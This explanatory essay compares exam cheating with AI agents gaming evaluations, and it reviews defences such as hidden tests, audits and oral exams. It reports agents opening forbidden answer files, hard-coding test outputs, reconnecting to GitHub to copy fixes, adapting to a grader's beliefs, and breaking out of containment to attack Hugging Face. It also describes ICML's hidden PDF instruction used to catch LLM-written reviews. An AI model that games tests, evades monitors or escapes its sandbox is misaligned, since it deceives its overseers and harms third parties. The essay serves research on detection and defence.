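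*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on ten kinds of work, from mathematical proofs to jigsaw puzzles. Each task made clear that the user expected independent work, and most contained a clue to where the agent could find a forbidden answer. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. In one case, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its abilities. After seven of its designs were rejected, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that it should not look, and opened the file in its next step.

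These scores need care because several of the tasks cannot be passed honestly. The jigsaw checker rejects the correct number of pieces, and the writing checker gives a good result only to text that nearly matches another candidate's. CheatBench therefore mostly measures what agents do after honest work has repeatedly failed. Wording also affects how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues reran another researcher's chess test, which had asked agents to beat the best chess programs. When they instead asked agents to demonstrate their ability against "other players", GPT-6 Astra secretly consulted a chess program in 15 per cent of games, down from 90 per cent.

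Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt produced the most useful result for the comparison with contracts. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 47 to 3 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46 to 13. Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 75 to 59, and METR had found that similar instructions barely affected o3 on one task. Astra and Fable followed the rule much better when it was written down, although the tasks had already made it fairly plain, whereas the worker moving boxes avoids the vase without being told to.

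Agents did not seem to cheat less when they suspected they were being watched. They cheated in 75 per cent of the episodes in which they wrote that the task might be a test of their honesty, and in 62 per cent of the others. Harder tasks may have prompted both the suspicion and the cheating, so this doesn't show that suspicion increases cheating.

Frequent cheating can make an evaluation almost useless. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

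In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face for several days, causing damage outside the test. Working at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked and get it to accept their cheats. A student who broke into another university to find out how her own would mark her exam would have the same motive, but she would risk losing her degree and possibly going to prison.

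### Whether models pursue the grader's approval

A model may cheat out of habit, because similar tricks earned reward in training, or it may work out what the grader rewards and produce that. Warnings don't affect habitual cheating, but a model that adapts to the grader should behave differently when its information about the grader changes.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the source of the finding about o3 that Rogero reports. They took an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run, made two copies of each, and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences.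 The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when they said it rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents set the grader against another authority because, if they had described only the grader's taste, a model that wanted to please its users might have inferred that users shared it. The researchers also kept the claims out of the prompt because a capable model might have recognised a test there. To check the method, they trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified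 whom each model had learned to please.

Training an open-weight OpenAI model to cheat on tests had a similar effect to further training of o3, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The o3 results come from a training run without safety training, so they do not describe the released model, and the trend varied between tasks. The test also cannot show whether a model treats approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, like a student who wants a good mark for the sake of her degree.

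On this task, the late version of o3 resembled the student much more than the boat. Documents about an honest grader reduced broken promises to 9 per cent, without any reward or penalty for keeping the promise. Institutions rely on the same effect when they announce that they will punish plagiarism. In both cases, good behaviour that depends on a belief about the grader may disappear when the student or model concludes that the grader is absent, careless or easy to fool.

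### Reputation, attempts and access

A freelancer who fails to deliver gets a bad review that her next employer can read. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model has no such record. It usually starts each attempt without any memory of the others, and cheating in one affects the rest only through the reward it earned. After release, reputation belongs mainly to the developer. OpenAI may lose customers after a report of high cheating rates, but the model changes only if OpenAI decides to retrain it.

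The number of attempts differs even more. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 finds a particular exploit. A student who writes 20 essays has a 0.2 per cent chance of finding it. A training run with 100,000 attempts will find it about ten times on average, and the chance of missing it is less than one in 20,000. A flaw that would go unnoticed for years in a school may therefore be found within days in training. People narrow the difference by copying each other, as the simulated labs do and as the customers of paper mills do for a fee. Copies of a trained model don't need to learn exploits from each other, because they all start with whatever was learned in training.

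Skill at searching also matters. On a matched set of tasks, Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came across fewer of the planted clues than newer agents and acted on fewer of those they found. The next model may therefore exploit a weakness in an evaluation that last year's model did not.

Developers can study and correct a model in ways that a teacher can't study or correct a student. They can make two copies of a model, give them opposite beliefs about the grader and compare what each does. They can also monitor the model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor used on Claude Opus 4.8 that found, in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, signs that the model was tracking a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned. Developers can also return a model to its state before it learned to cheat. Anthropic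 rolled back a training run in which, according to Phan and colleagues, agents had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

Employers also have to work with whatever aims their workers already have. When nobody can measure a job, economists' remedy is to sell the business to the worker, who then cares about all of its profits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the equivalent for AI would be to give the system the true human goal. Developers could do that in principle, since they set what the system learns to pursue, but they would first have to express the goal in a form that training can use.

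Even with access to a model, developers may miss bad behaviour that it has learned to hide. METR found it fairly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR would worry more if later models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might only be concealing it.

### When a person sets the aim and a machine cheats

Many real cases involve both a person and a model. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis and colleagues asked people to report the results of die rolls and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Some participants reported the results themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules for it, choosing its training data, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

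| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| For themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| By choosing training data | About half |
| By setting a goal | Under 16% |

The temptation was the same in every row, but participants had to spell out the lie more plainly in some than in others. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" can hardly miss what it means, whereas someone who moves a dial towards profit never has to mention a false number. Much of the honesty that institutions rely on may come from people's discomfort with spelling out a lie, and a vague instruction to a machine removes that discomfort.

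A human assistant offers a second safeguard because he can refuse. In further experiments, participants wrote plain-language instructions for either a person or a language model. They did not consistently ask for more cheating from machines than from people. But most human assistants refused fully dishonest instructions, while the models usually complied. Adding instructions against dishonesty, known as guardrails, reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. General appeals to ethics had little effect. A specific ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed with the user's own instructions, worked best. The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

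Setting a reward is somewhat like moving the dial in the experiment, since the developer chooses a goal and leaves the methods to training. But the developer usually loses from the cheating, while the participants gained from it. A company that tells an AI agent to raise the company's ranking by any means is a closer match. Rules that apply only to the agent would not cover the person who chose the goal and has a reason to keep it vague.

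### A checklist for defences

Some defences, like keeping phones out of an exam hall, depend very little on what the gamer is like. When Thaman hid the answer files, protected the scoring scripts and tightened the checks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent with no significant loss of successful work. Most institutional defences depend more on the gamer's features. Before borrowing one, a designer can check which of the features below it requires, and whether a model in training has them or something else could replace them.

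| Feature a defence may depend on | People | Models in training |
|---|---|---|
| The gamer decides to game | Often, but careers can also select bad habits in honest people | Training can select an exploit without any plan, and recent models sometimes plan as well |
| The gamer knows what the evaluator really wants | Usually | Language models often do, while simpler programs such as the boat do not |
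| Unwritten rules restrain the gamer | Often, through guilt, criticism and fear of dismissal | Unreliably, and some models keep a written rule much better |
| Expected consequences change behaviour | Yes | Some models respond to what they have learned about the grader, but otherwise only rewards and penalties that training applies have an effect |
| Past conduct follows the gamer | Yes, through records, reviews and references | Not from one attempt to the next, unless the developer builds in a record |
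| Attempts are few | Usually, although people copy each other's tricks | No, a run may include thousands or millions |
| A helper may refuse to cheat | Often | Less often, at least among the models that Köbis and colleagues tested |
| The evaluator can inspect, copy and alter the gamer | Hardly at all | Yes, although a model may learn to hide what it does |

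## Hidden tests, supervised conditions and random audits

Hidden tests and supervised exams work on almost any student, and AI developers have built versions of both into model training. Traps and audits depend more on what the gamer knows and how it learns, so they are harder to transfer from students to models.

### Hidden tests

An exam board publishes its syllabus but keeps the questions secret. The economist Edward Lazear argued in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) that whether secrecy makes students learn more depends on how hard they find the material. He compares an exam to a police force that can patrol only part of a road. Drivers who know where the police are will slow down there and speed everywhere else. Drivers who don't know will slow down everywhere if the chance of a fine is large enough to matter, and otherwise will speed everywhere.

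Suppose a syllabus has ten topics, the exam covers two, and a good answer on a tested topic is worth ten hours of work to a student. If the exam board announces the two topics, anyone who can learn a topic in under ten hours will learn those two and skip the rest. If the board picks them at random, each topic has a one-in-five chance of coming up, so learning it is worth only two hours. A student who needs one hour per topic will learn all ten, but a student who needs four will learn none. Lazear concludes that examiners should tell people who find learning hard exactly what the test requires, and be vaguer with those who learn easily.

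A set of tests that a coding agent can run while it works is like an announced exam. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests checked features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests might join two tables, group rows or filter results, while a hidden test did all three in one query. The instructions asked for such combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets.

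The agents scored nearly full marks on the visible tests but much lower on the hidden tests. For the agent Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points. Large gaps were more common on large projects. The gap that only a tenth of runs exceeded grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. One agent was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, but instead produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

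Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. The lookup table is clearly gaming, but a program whose features fail to work together may be an honest attempt at something difficult. Less capable models had larger gaps, as one would also expect if combining features is hard.

Hiding every test can hurt honest performance. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tests to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. When the tests were hidden, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Like Lazear's slower students, they did worse without guidance about what to aim for. When agents could read the tests but not edit them, their performance on the original tasks recovered, but they could still cheat by writing code that recognised a particular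 test and returned the expected answer.

Another option is to publish some tests and grade on altered versions. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks include upgrading software to meet new versions of public standards, does this because an agent could otherwise copy the published answers into its program. For software that runs the cryptocurrency Ethereum, the graders change details such as account balances, which changes the correct outputs. This is a more elaborate version of renaming the trains in Helff and colleagues' puzzles. The developers also attacked their own graders before using them, and they give no reward if a program prevents some of the tests from running.

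If a developer uses the result of a hidden test as the reward, training favours whatever passes the test, even though the model never reads it. Schools have a slower version of this problem when they reuse questions and older pupils pass them on. Developers therefore also need held-out tests, whose results never affect the reward. A widening gap between scores on the rewarded tests and the held-out tests would be a sign that the reward is failing.

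Keeping the tests secret also achieves little if the answers are available elsewhere. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training agents on mixed tasks, reports that models recovered bug fixes from a project's saved history and copied finished code from leftover folders. The developers deleted these files and restored the original tests before scoring.

### Supervised conditions

Remote exams became common during the Covid-19 pandemic, and some examination bodies have since largely abandoned them. The clearest case of a body doing so because of AI is the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which is based in Britain and has almost 260,000 members. It stopped selling places in remote on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams into centres from March 2026. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* exempts countries without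 a centre and attributes the change to security concerns "as technology evolves". Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said cheating methods were outpacing the safeguards, and that ACCA said AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point". City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* reports that ACCA found online tests too difficult to police.

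Other bodies have also moved exams to test centres, for reasons that may have less to do with AI. The LSAT, an admissions test for American law schools, returned to test centres in August 2026. Susan Krinsky, writing for the organisation that runs the test, cites security and integrity in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to businesses that helped people cheat on the remote test in mainland China. In July 2026 the Institute of Actuaries of India's *Transition to the Centre-Based Online Examination format from November 2026* announced the end of exams from home, citing integrity and confidentiality.

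Supervised exams are inconvenient for candidates who live far from a centre or cannot easily travel, and exceptions for them can become loopholes. ACCA cancels the result of anyone who takes a remote exam in a different country from the one they selected when booking. An examiner could compare results before and after the change to find out whether remote exams had overstated ability. If marks fell sharply among candidates who used to sit at home but not among those who had always used a centre, cheating would be a likely explanation. A small fall might only reflect unfamiliar surroundings.

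The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba faced a similar problem when it trained agents to fix real software bugs. Programmers had already published the fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub, so an agent with internet access could look them up. The team first removed the links and labels that could lead an agent from its copy of a project to later versions, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). But later in training, agents reconnected their copies to GitHub or downloaded new ones.

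The team decided against cutting off the internet completely, because agents needed it to install software and read documentation. Instead, the team blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word associated with downloading, and told the agent what it had done wrong. After checking agents' attempts by hand, the team reported that it had effectively eliminated the cheating.

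Exam invigilators allow a few items, such as pens and an approved calculator, and exclude everything else. The Qwen team instead banned certain commands and allowed the rest, so it had to foresee every route to the answer. In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), the team reported that agents still found shortcuts even after it had removed later versions from project histories and switched off the internet for tasks that did not need it.

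Some shortcuts worked much better than others. Agents passed in 41 per cent of the attempts in which they interfered with the scoring system, compared with 60 per cent of attempts overall. Perhaps they interfered mostly on tasks they were already failing. Agents retrieved solution files in only 4 per cent of attempts, but 72 per cent of those passed. Training will tend to reinforce a shortcut that passes more often than honest work, so comparing success rates can reveal which restriction is failing.

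The team then added a monitor that searched the record of each attempt for suspicious actions, such as opening the published fix, and reduced the reward when it found one. An AI reviewer regularly examined new attempts and added recurring tricks to the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent, and the share they passed without triggering it rose from 40 to 61 per cent.

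These results are encouraging, but the same monitor both trained the model and measured its cheating. If the model had found a trick that wasn't on the list, that trick would have counted as honest work in the results. The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve.

Some evidence suggests that restrictions continue to help after developers lift them. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes another coding agent, whose developers blocked attempts to fetch solutions throughout training. When they removed the block for a test, the agent's performance fell slightly. They suggest that it tried to cheat but had never learned to cheat well. A more capable agent might need less practice, and it might attack the restriction itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had first compromised the research systems that were meant to contain them.

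### Planted traps

A trap offers a shortcut that leaves evidence when somebody takes it. ICML used one in 2026 to enforce its rules on AI in peer review. Some reviewers could use language models to understand papers and polish their reviews, while others agreed not to use them. ICML's *LLM Policy* allowed the second group only inadvertent use, through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The organisers kept reviewers who had strongly preferred to use AI out of this group.

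*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trap worked. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, that told language models to include both phrases in the review. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review containing both was very strong evidence that the reviewer had given the file to a chatbot. The organisers did not use general AI-text detectors, and someone checked every flagged review by hand.

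The conference found that 506 reviewers had broken the rule in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of all reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and the conference rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2 per cent of all submissions. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using AI in more than half of their reviews.

False accusations were very unlikely. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole no-AI group at 0.0001. Missed cases were probably common, because the method was public for almost the entire review period and reviewers could remove the instruction or reword the chatbot's text. Some models also failed to follow the instruction. The 1 per cent figure also includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate in the no-AI group must have been higher.

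Baumann and colleagues cite the same figures but call the rule impossible to enforce. It can't be enforced against a reviewer who reads the chatbot's draft and writes her own version, but the organisers did enforce it against hundreds who pasted the text in. It is unclear whether this improved the reviews, and Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the flagged ones.

The advance agreement made the results easier to interpret, because nobody in the no-AI group could reasonably think a chatbot-written review was acceptable. Traps for AI agents often leave more doubt about what is allowed. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set of tasks in which the researchers had changed a single expected answer. Phan and colleagues object that an agent faced with contradictory tests may repair them and say so openly, which isn't obviously cheating. When Zhong and colleagues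 gave agents a way to stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on another set fell from 54 to 9 per cent, but the change had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Phan and colleagues tried to avoid this ambiguity in CheatBench by making the tasks look possible and not penalising agents for finding a clue. In one task, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken. The image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. The agent may read the metadata, but trying to open the file counts as cheating. Phan and colleagues still warn that a low score shows only that an agent ignored the shortcuts they had planted.

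Developers can also use traps in training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also change the target in its solution file. A second check uses the original target, so the developer can see exactly when the model cheats. When researchers penalised these cases during training, cheating stayed below 20 per cent and honest performance continued to improve.

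A model that learns to avoid a trap after being penalised for it has not necessarily learned to avoid shortcuts in general. The penalties may also teach it to hide what it does. A developer could check by testing the model on several quite different traps that were kept out of training. If it avoids only the traps it was penalised for, it has learned to recognise those traps, much like a reviewer who learns to search PDFs for hidden text.

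### Random audits

An audit examines some of the work more carefully than the ordinary evaluation does. Suppose that a successful exploit earns 1 and a failure earns 0. Let h be the chance of succeeding honestly, d the chance that an audit detects an exploit, and F the penalty for a detected one, who also loses the reward. On average, an exploit earns (1 − d) − dF, so gaming stops paying when

(1 − d) − dF < h, or equivalently F > (1 − d − h)/d.

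The table gives the value that F must exceed.

| Chance of detection | Honest work never succeeds (h = 0) | Succeeds 30% of the time | Succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| 20% | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.4 | No penalty needed |

At a detection rate of 20 per cent, a penalty of 3 is enough to deter someone who succeeds honestly 30 per cent of the time, but not someone who never does. Cheating is therefore more tempting on hard tasks, where people give up little chance of honest success by cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents cheated in 38 per cent of tasks when they could try again after failing, and in 33 per cent when they could not.

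The formula assumes that audits never flag honest work. If they wrongly flagged 5 per cent of it, with the same penalty, F would have to exceed about 3.4 instead of 2.5 when d = 0.2 and h = 0.3. If audits flagged honest work as often as exploits, no penalty would be large enough to deter exploits.

An announced audit can deter students before anyone has checked an essay, because deterrence depends on the detection rate they expect, which may be higher than the real one. Announcing when and where audits will take place can also help. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of intense surveillance.

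The formula shows how this could work at a university that can check only a tenth of its essays. If it spreads the checks evenly over ten courses of equal size and the penalty is 4, an exploit is worth 0.5 on average. Gaming is then the better choice for any student whose chance of succeeding honestly is below one half. If the university instead picks two courses at random, tells their students in advance and checks half of their essays, an exploit there is worth −1.5 on average and is never worthwhile, but no essays are checked in the other eight courses. With a penalty of 10, spreading the checks evenly would deter students in all ten courses, so concentrating them would be a mistake. The choice resembles Lazear's choice between announcing the exam topics and keeping them secret.

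In ordinary reinforcement learning, an announcement is a poor substitute for penalties. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers told four models in training not to exploit the tests, which delayed and reduced the exploits but did not prevent them. One model could still identify the tricks as reward hacking, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. A model like the late version of o3, which adapted to what it had read about the grader, might respond more to an announced audit.

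Training therefore usually has to apply the penalty to a sample of the model's own attempts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer generally cannot tell from the rewards alone which accepted answers are wrong. Audits provide this information, and they reduce wrong answers if the resulting correction is stronger than the pressure from the faulty reward. The penalty in the formula above has to meet a similar condition.

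In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested audits on Qwen3-4B, a small model learning to solve programming problems. The model could cheat by supplying its own tests, and was already doing so in about a quarter of its attempts. A pass earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. The researchers ran the full tests on a third of the passes, chosen at random, and scored any exploit they caught at −2.5. After 40 training steps, the model was cheating in 36 to 56 per cent of attempts, depending on the run and how they drew the sample, compared with 53 per cent without audits.

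The formula helps explain why random audits did so little. If we rescale the points so that a failure earns 0 and a pass earns 1, the penalty is also 1. With a detection rate of one third, an exploit earns about a third of a point on average, which is more than honest work earns on a problem the model solves less than a third of the time.

Li and colleagues then used the same budget to check the problems where the fewest answers passed. The training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A pass gets a bigger boost when few others in its group pass. In a group of 16, the boost is 3.75 for a single pass, but 0.97 for each pass if there are eight. Checking the groups with the fewest passes therefore catches the exploits that would be reinforced most. In all three runs, this nearly eliminated cheating within about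 ten steps and used about half as many checks as random audits.

The size of the penalty mattered too. When a caught exploit scored the same 0.5 points as an ordinary failure, targeted audits left the cheating rate at 46 per cent. If every pass in a group is an exploit and the audit catches them all, every answer gets the same score, so training does not steer the model away from the exploit.

Very large penalties can't reliably make up for rare audits when training a model, though they might with people. In these runs, GRPO also divided by the spread of scores in each group, so no penalty could push a single answer in a group of 16 down by more than 3.75. Li and colleagues tried auditing a tenth of passes with a penalty four times as large on the rescaled points. Cheating almost disappeared, but it returned as training continued and reached 45 per cent. Auditing a fifth of passes with the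 original penalty kept cheating below 0.3 per cent.

These experiments used only two training environments, small models and an accurate full check. If the full check had blind spots, training would push the model towards them. A developer whose strongest check is an LLM judge should therefore expect worse results.

Targeted audits also give a misleading picture of how much cheating remains. When caught exploits received only the ordinary failing score, cheating spread to problems where most answers passed, which the audits rarely checked. The share of exploits in groups where at least 12 of 16 answers passed rose from about half to more than 80 per cent. To notice such a shift, a developer also needs to audit a small random sample of all passes.

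## Asking for explanations and checking the process

An audit works only if someone can tell good work from bad by looking closely. When that takes too long, or the finished work shows too little, an evaluator can ask for an explanation of the work or a record of how it was made. For example, a teacher can ask a student why she dropped an argument from her essay, and she will have to invent a reason if she pasted the essay from a chatbot.

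The request has to be cheap for people who did or understood the work and expensive for everyone else. In the terms of Spence's signalling theory, let B be what passing is worth, c the cost of explaining for someone who understands the work, and C the cost for someone who does not. The request separates the two groups if

c < B < C.

Suppose getting a paper accepted is worth 20 hours of effort. An author who proved the theorem herself needs 3 hours to prepare a talk on it, while an author who got the proof from a chatbot needs 40 hours to learn the material. Only the first will give the talk. But if the chatbot also writes a script that the second author can deliver after 4 hours of practice, the second will give the talk too.

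The evaluator could then demand more work. A task six times as long would take the honest author 18 hours and the other author 24. That separates them again, but the honest author now spends 18 hours to gain something worth 20. The smaller the difference in time, the longer honest people have to spend on the check. If AI removes the difference entirely, as it nearly did for tailored cover letters, no amount of extra work will separate the two.

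### Authors and job candidates

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video with every submission to its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The programme committee feared that such authors would be unable to answer basic questions at their talks. STOC describes the new rules as experiments.

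STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen for 20 to 30 minutes and explain the problem, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare slides, but not to deliver the talk. If they don't upload a video, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits.

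That last rule fits badly with the committee's statement that the paper is still the main thing being evaluated. A paper with a correct and important theorem could be rejected because its author speaks poorly. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow worries that judging papers by their videos will hurt authors who are not native English speakers. He still expects the rule to discourage people who generate papers from a few prompts. He thinks that faking a video of an author would be too expensive for now, and that viewers could probably tell if an author was reading an AI-written script.

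Both barriers may weaken as AI improves. Even without AI, an author can record as many takes of the video as she likes, and she can avoid whatever she doesn't understand because nobody can interrupt her.

A live talk removes that option. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) reports a proposal by a group of theory faculty for hiring in their field. Candidates would choose at most three of their works from July 2026 onwards for committees to consider, along with any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly than before, for example through a blackboard talk or longer interviews about the mathematics.

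The two parts of the proposal support each other. A committee can question someone closely about three papers but not about thirty, and a candidate gains little from a fourth paper that no one will consider. The usual alternatives look weak. Theory papers list their authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. Fortnow expects authors to word their statements about AI use carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees judge people by them. He notes that many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated too. An AI interviewer could test candidates' understanding, but he suspects that departments would be uneasy about using one.

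### Oral exams

Students at New York University's Stern School of Business were submitting thoughtful project analyses, but many could not explain a single decision in their own work when their teachers questioned them in class. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) describe the exam they built in response. An AI voice agent questioned 36 students in autumn 2025, for an average of 22 minutes each, and 37 in spring 2026, for an average of 30 minutes. It asked about each student's project and then about a case from the course, and based its follow-up questions on the answers.

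Three language models from different companies marked each transcript on five criteria, read each other's marks and reasons, and then marked it again. Before conferring, all three gave the same mark on 29 per cent of the criteria in the first cohort and 49 per cent in the second. Afterwards, they agreed on 74 and 86 per cent. This later agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the models were no longer judging independently. Ipeirotis and Rizakos point out that agreement does not show that the marks are right. The instructor and a teaching assistant also informally marked the first cohort's exams, and the instructor gave up most of his more generous marks after reading the models' evidence.

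Students can rehearse for such an exam, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that a memorised answer fails after one or two follow-up questions, and that a student who has practised until she can handle any follow-up has learned the material. This is a good reply for a course, which is meant to produce understanding, but it depends on the questions being unpredictable. The first version of the agent was instructed to pick one of eight cases at random, yet it picked the same one in six of the first seven exams. For the second cohort, an ordinary program picked the cases.

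Live help is a harder problem. The students took the exam at home, recording themselves on a webcam, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that they could not detect a fluent student repeating answers from a second AI through an earpiece. With that help, explaining is about equally hard for everybody, so the exam no longer separates the two groups. An exam taken at home with a chatbot also doesn't let instructors look students in the eye and ask whether they know the material, which NYU's vice provost for AI, Clay Shirky, told Fortune (2026) they want to do.

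Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, tested a typed version at the University of Illinois, with a supervised final exam on locked-down computers. Eleven students made 41 attempts across the course, none of which counted towards a grade. One AI agent talked to the student while a second, hidden agent held the marking scheme and told the first what to ask about next. The first agent did not have the answers, so students could not trick it into revealing them.

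Even so, some answers leaked. When a student said little, the hidden agent sometimes included terms from the marking scheme in its guidance, the interviewer used them in a question, and the student got credit for agreeing. Challen and Zilles had another model re-mark the transcripts. It gave the same grade in only 35 per cent of cases, and gave the top grade twice, compared with 20 times for the original system. Re-marking with the original model produced a similar result, so most of the difference came from marking during the conversation instead of afterwards. They now plan to base grades on a second reading of the whole transcript.

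Human examiners are not a very reliable standard either. When Challen and Zilles each marked the same ten transcripts, they agreed on six. They also cite research on a British clinical exam, where examiner strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

About two thirds of the students who answered the NYU surveys said that the spoken exam tested their actual understanding, but 83 per cent of the first cohort and 63 per cent of the second found it more stressful than a written exam. It also favours people who can quickly put their thoughts into English, which is a separate skill from understanding product management. NYU Stern's *Viva*, the public version of the tool, has now been used to examine more than 1,000 students, and instructors decide the final grades.

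### Drafts and version histories

A teacher can also look at how an essay developed. Markus Goldbach, a founder who used to build plagiarism detectors, explains in the Newsweek opinion piece *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that a university can produce the source of copied text at a hearing, but an AI detector supplies only a number. He cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of 91 essays by non-native speakers of English. He recommends assessing how students develop and defend their work instead. Times Higher Education's *Assessing students’ academic writing when AI can produce a first draft* (2026) gives teachers similar advice.

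The simplest record is the version history that a word processor keeps. *Reviewing students' version histories for AI* describes how an instructor at Northeastern University required students to provide a link to theirs. Between 10 and 20 per cent forgot, and he gave them a zero until they provided it. He found the policy a hassle but believes it reduced misconduct. He had no comparison group, and students may instead have become better at hiding AI use.

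Students can now use software to fake a document's writing history. If 1,000 words appear in a document at 11:59 pm, the student probably pasted them in. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* reports that companies therefore sell autotyping apps, which enter a chatbot's essay gradually, as if a person were writing it. A student can then produce a fake history with little effort instead of spending hours writing.

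More detailed records can make faking harder again. *Humanly* (2026) presents a writing platform that logs which text the student typed, pasted or produced with AI, and looks for signs of automated typing. But a student can still read a chatbot's essay from her phone and type it in herself, and closer monitoring intrudes more on everyone. Privacy was already an objection when Young (2024) reported on the practice in *Should Instructors Ask Students to Show Document Histories*. A history is probably most useful as a source of questions. A teacher can ask why the second draft lost a paragraph, for example, and an autotyper can't supply the student's answer.

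### Rewarding the steps in training

The counterpart in AI training is a process-based reward, which scores each step of a model's reasoning, whereas an outcome-based reward scores only the result.

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, compared the two on competition mathematics. People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as right, wrong or neutral, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the labels. They scored each solution by the probability that every step was correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for the steps. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

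The researchers then generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. It was correct for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6 per cent for taking the most common answer. Step-by-step scores are therefore good for choosing among solutions, but these results don't cover what happens when a model trains against such scores for a long time.

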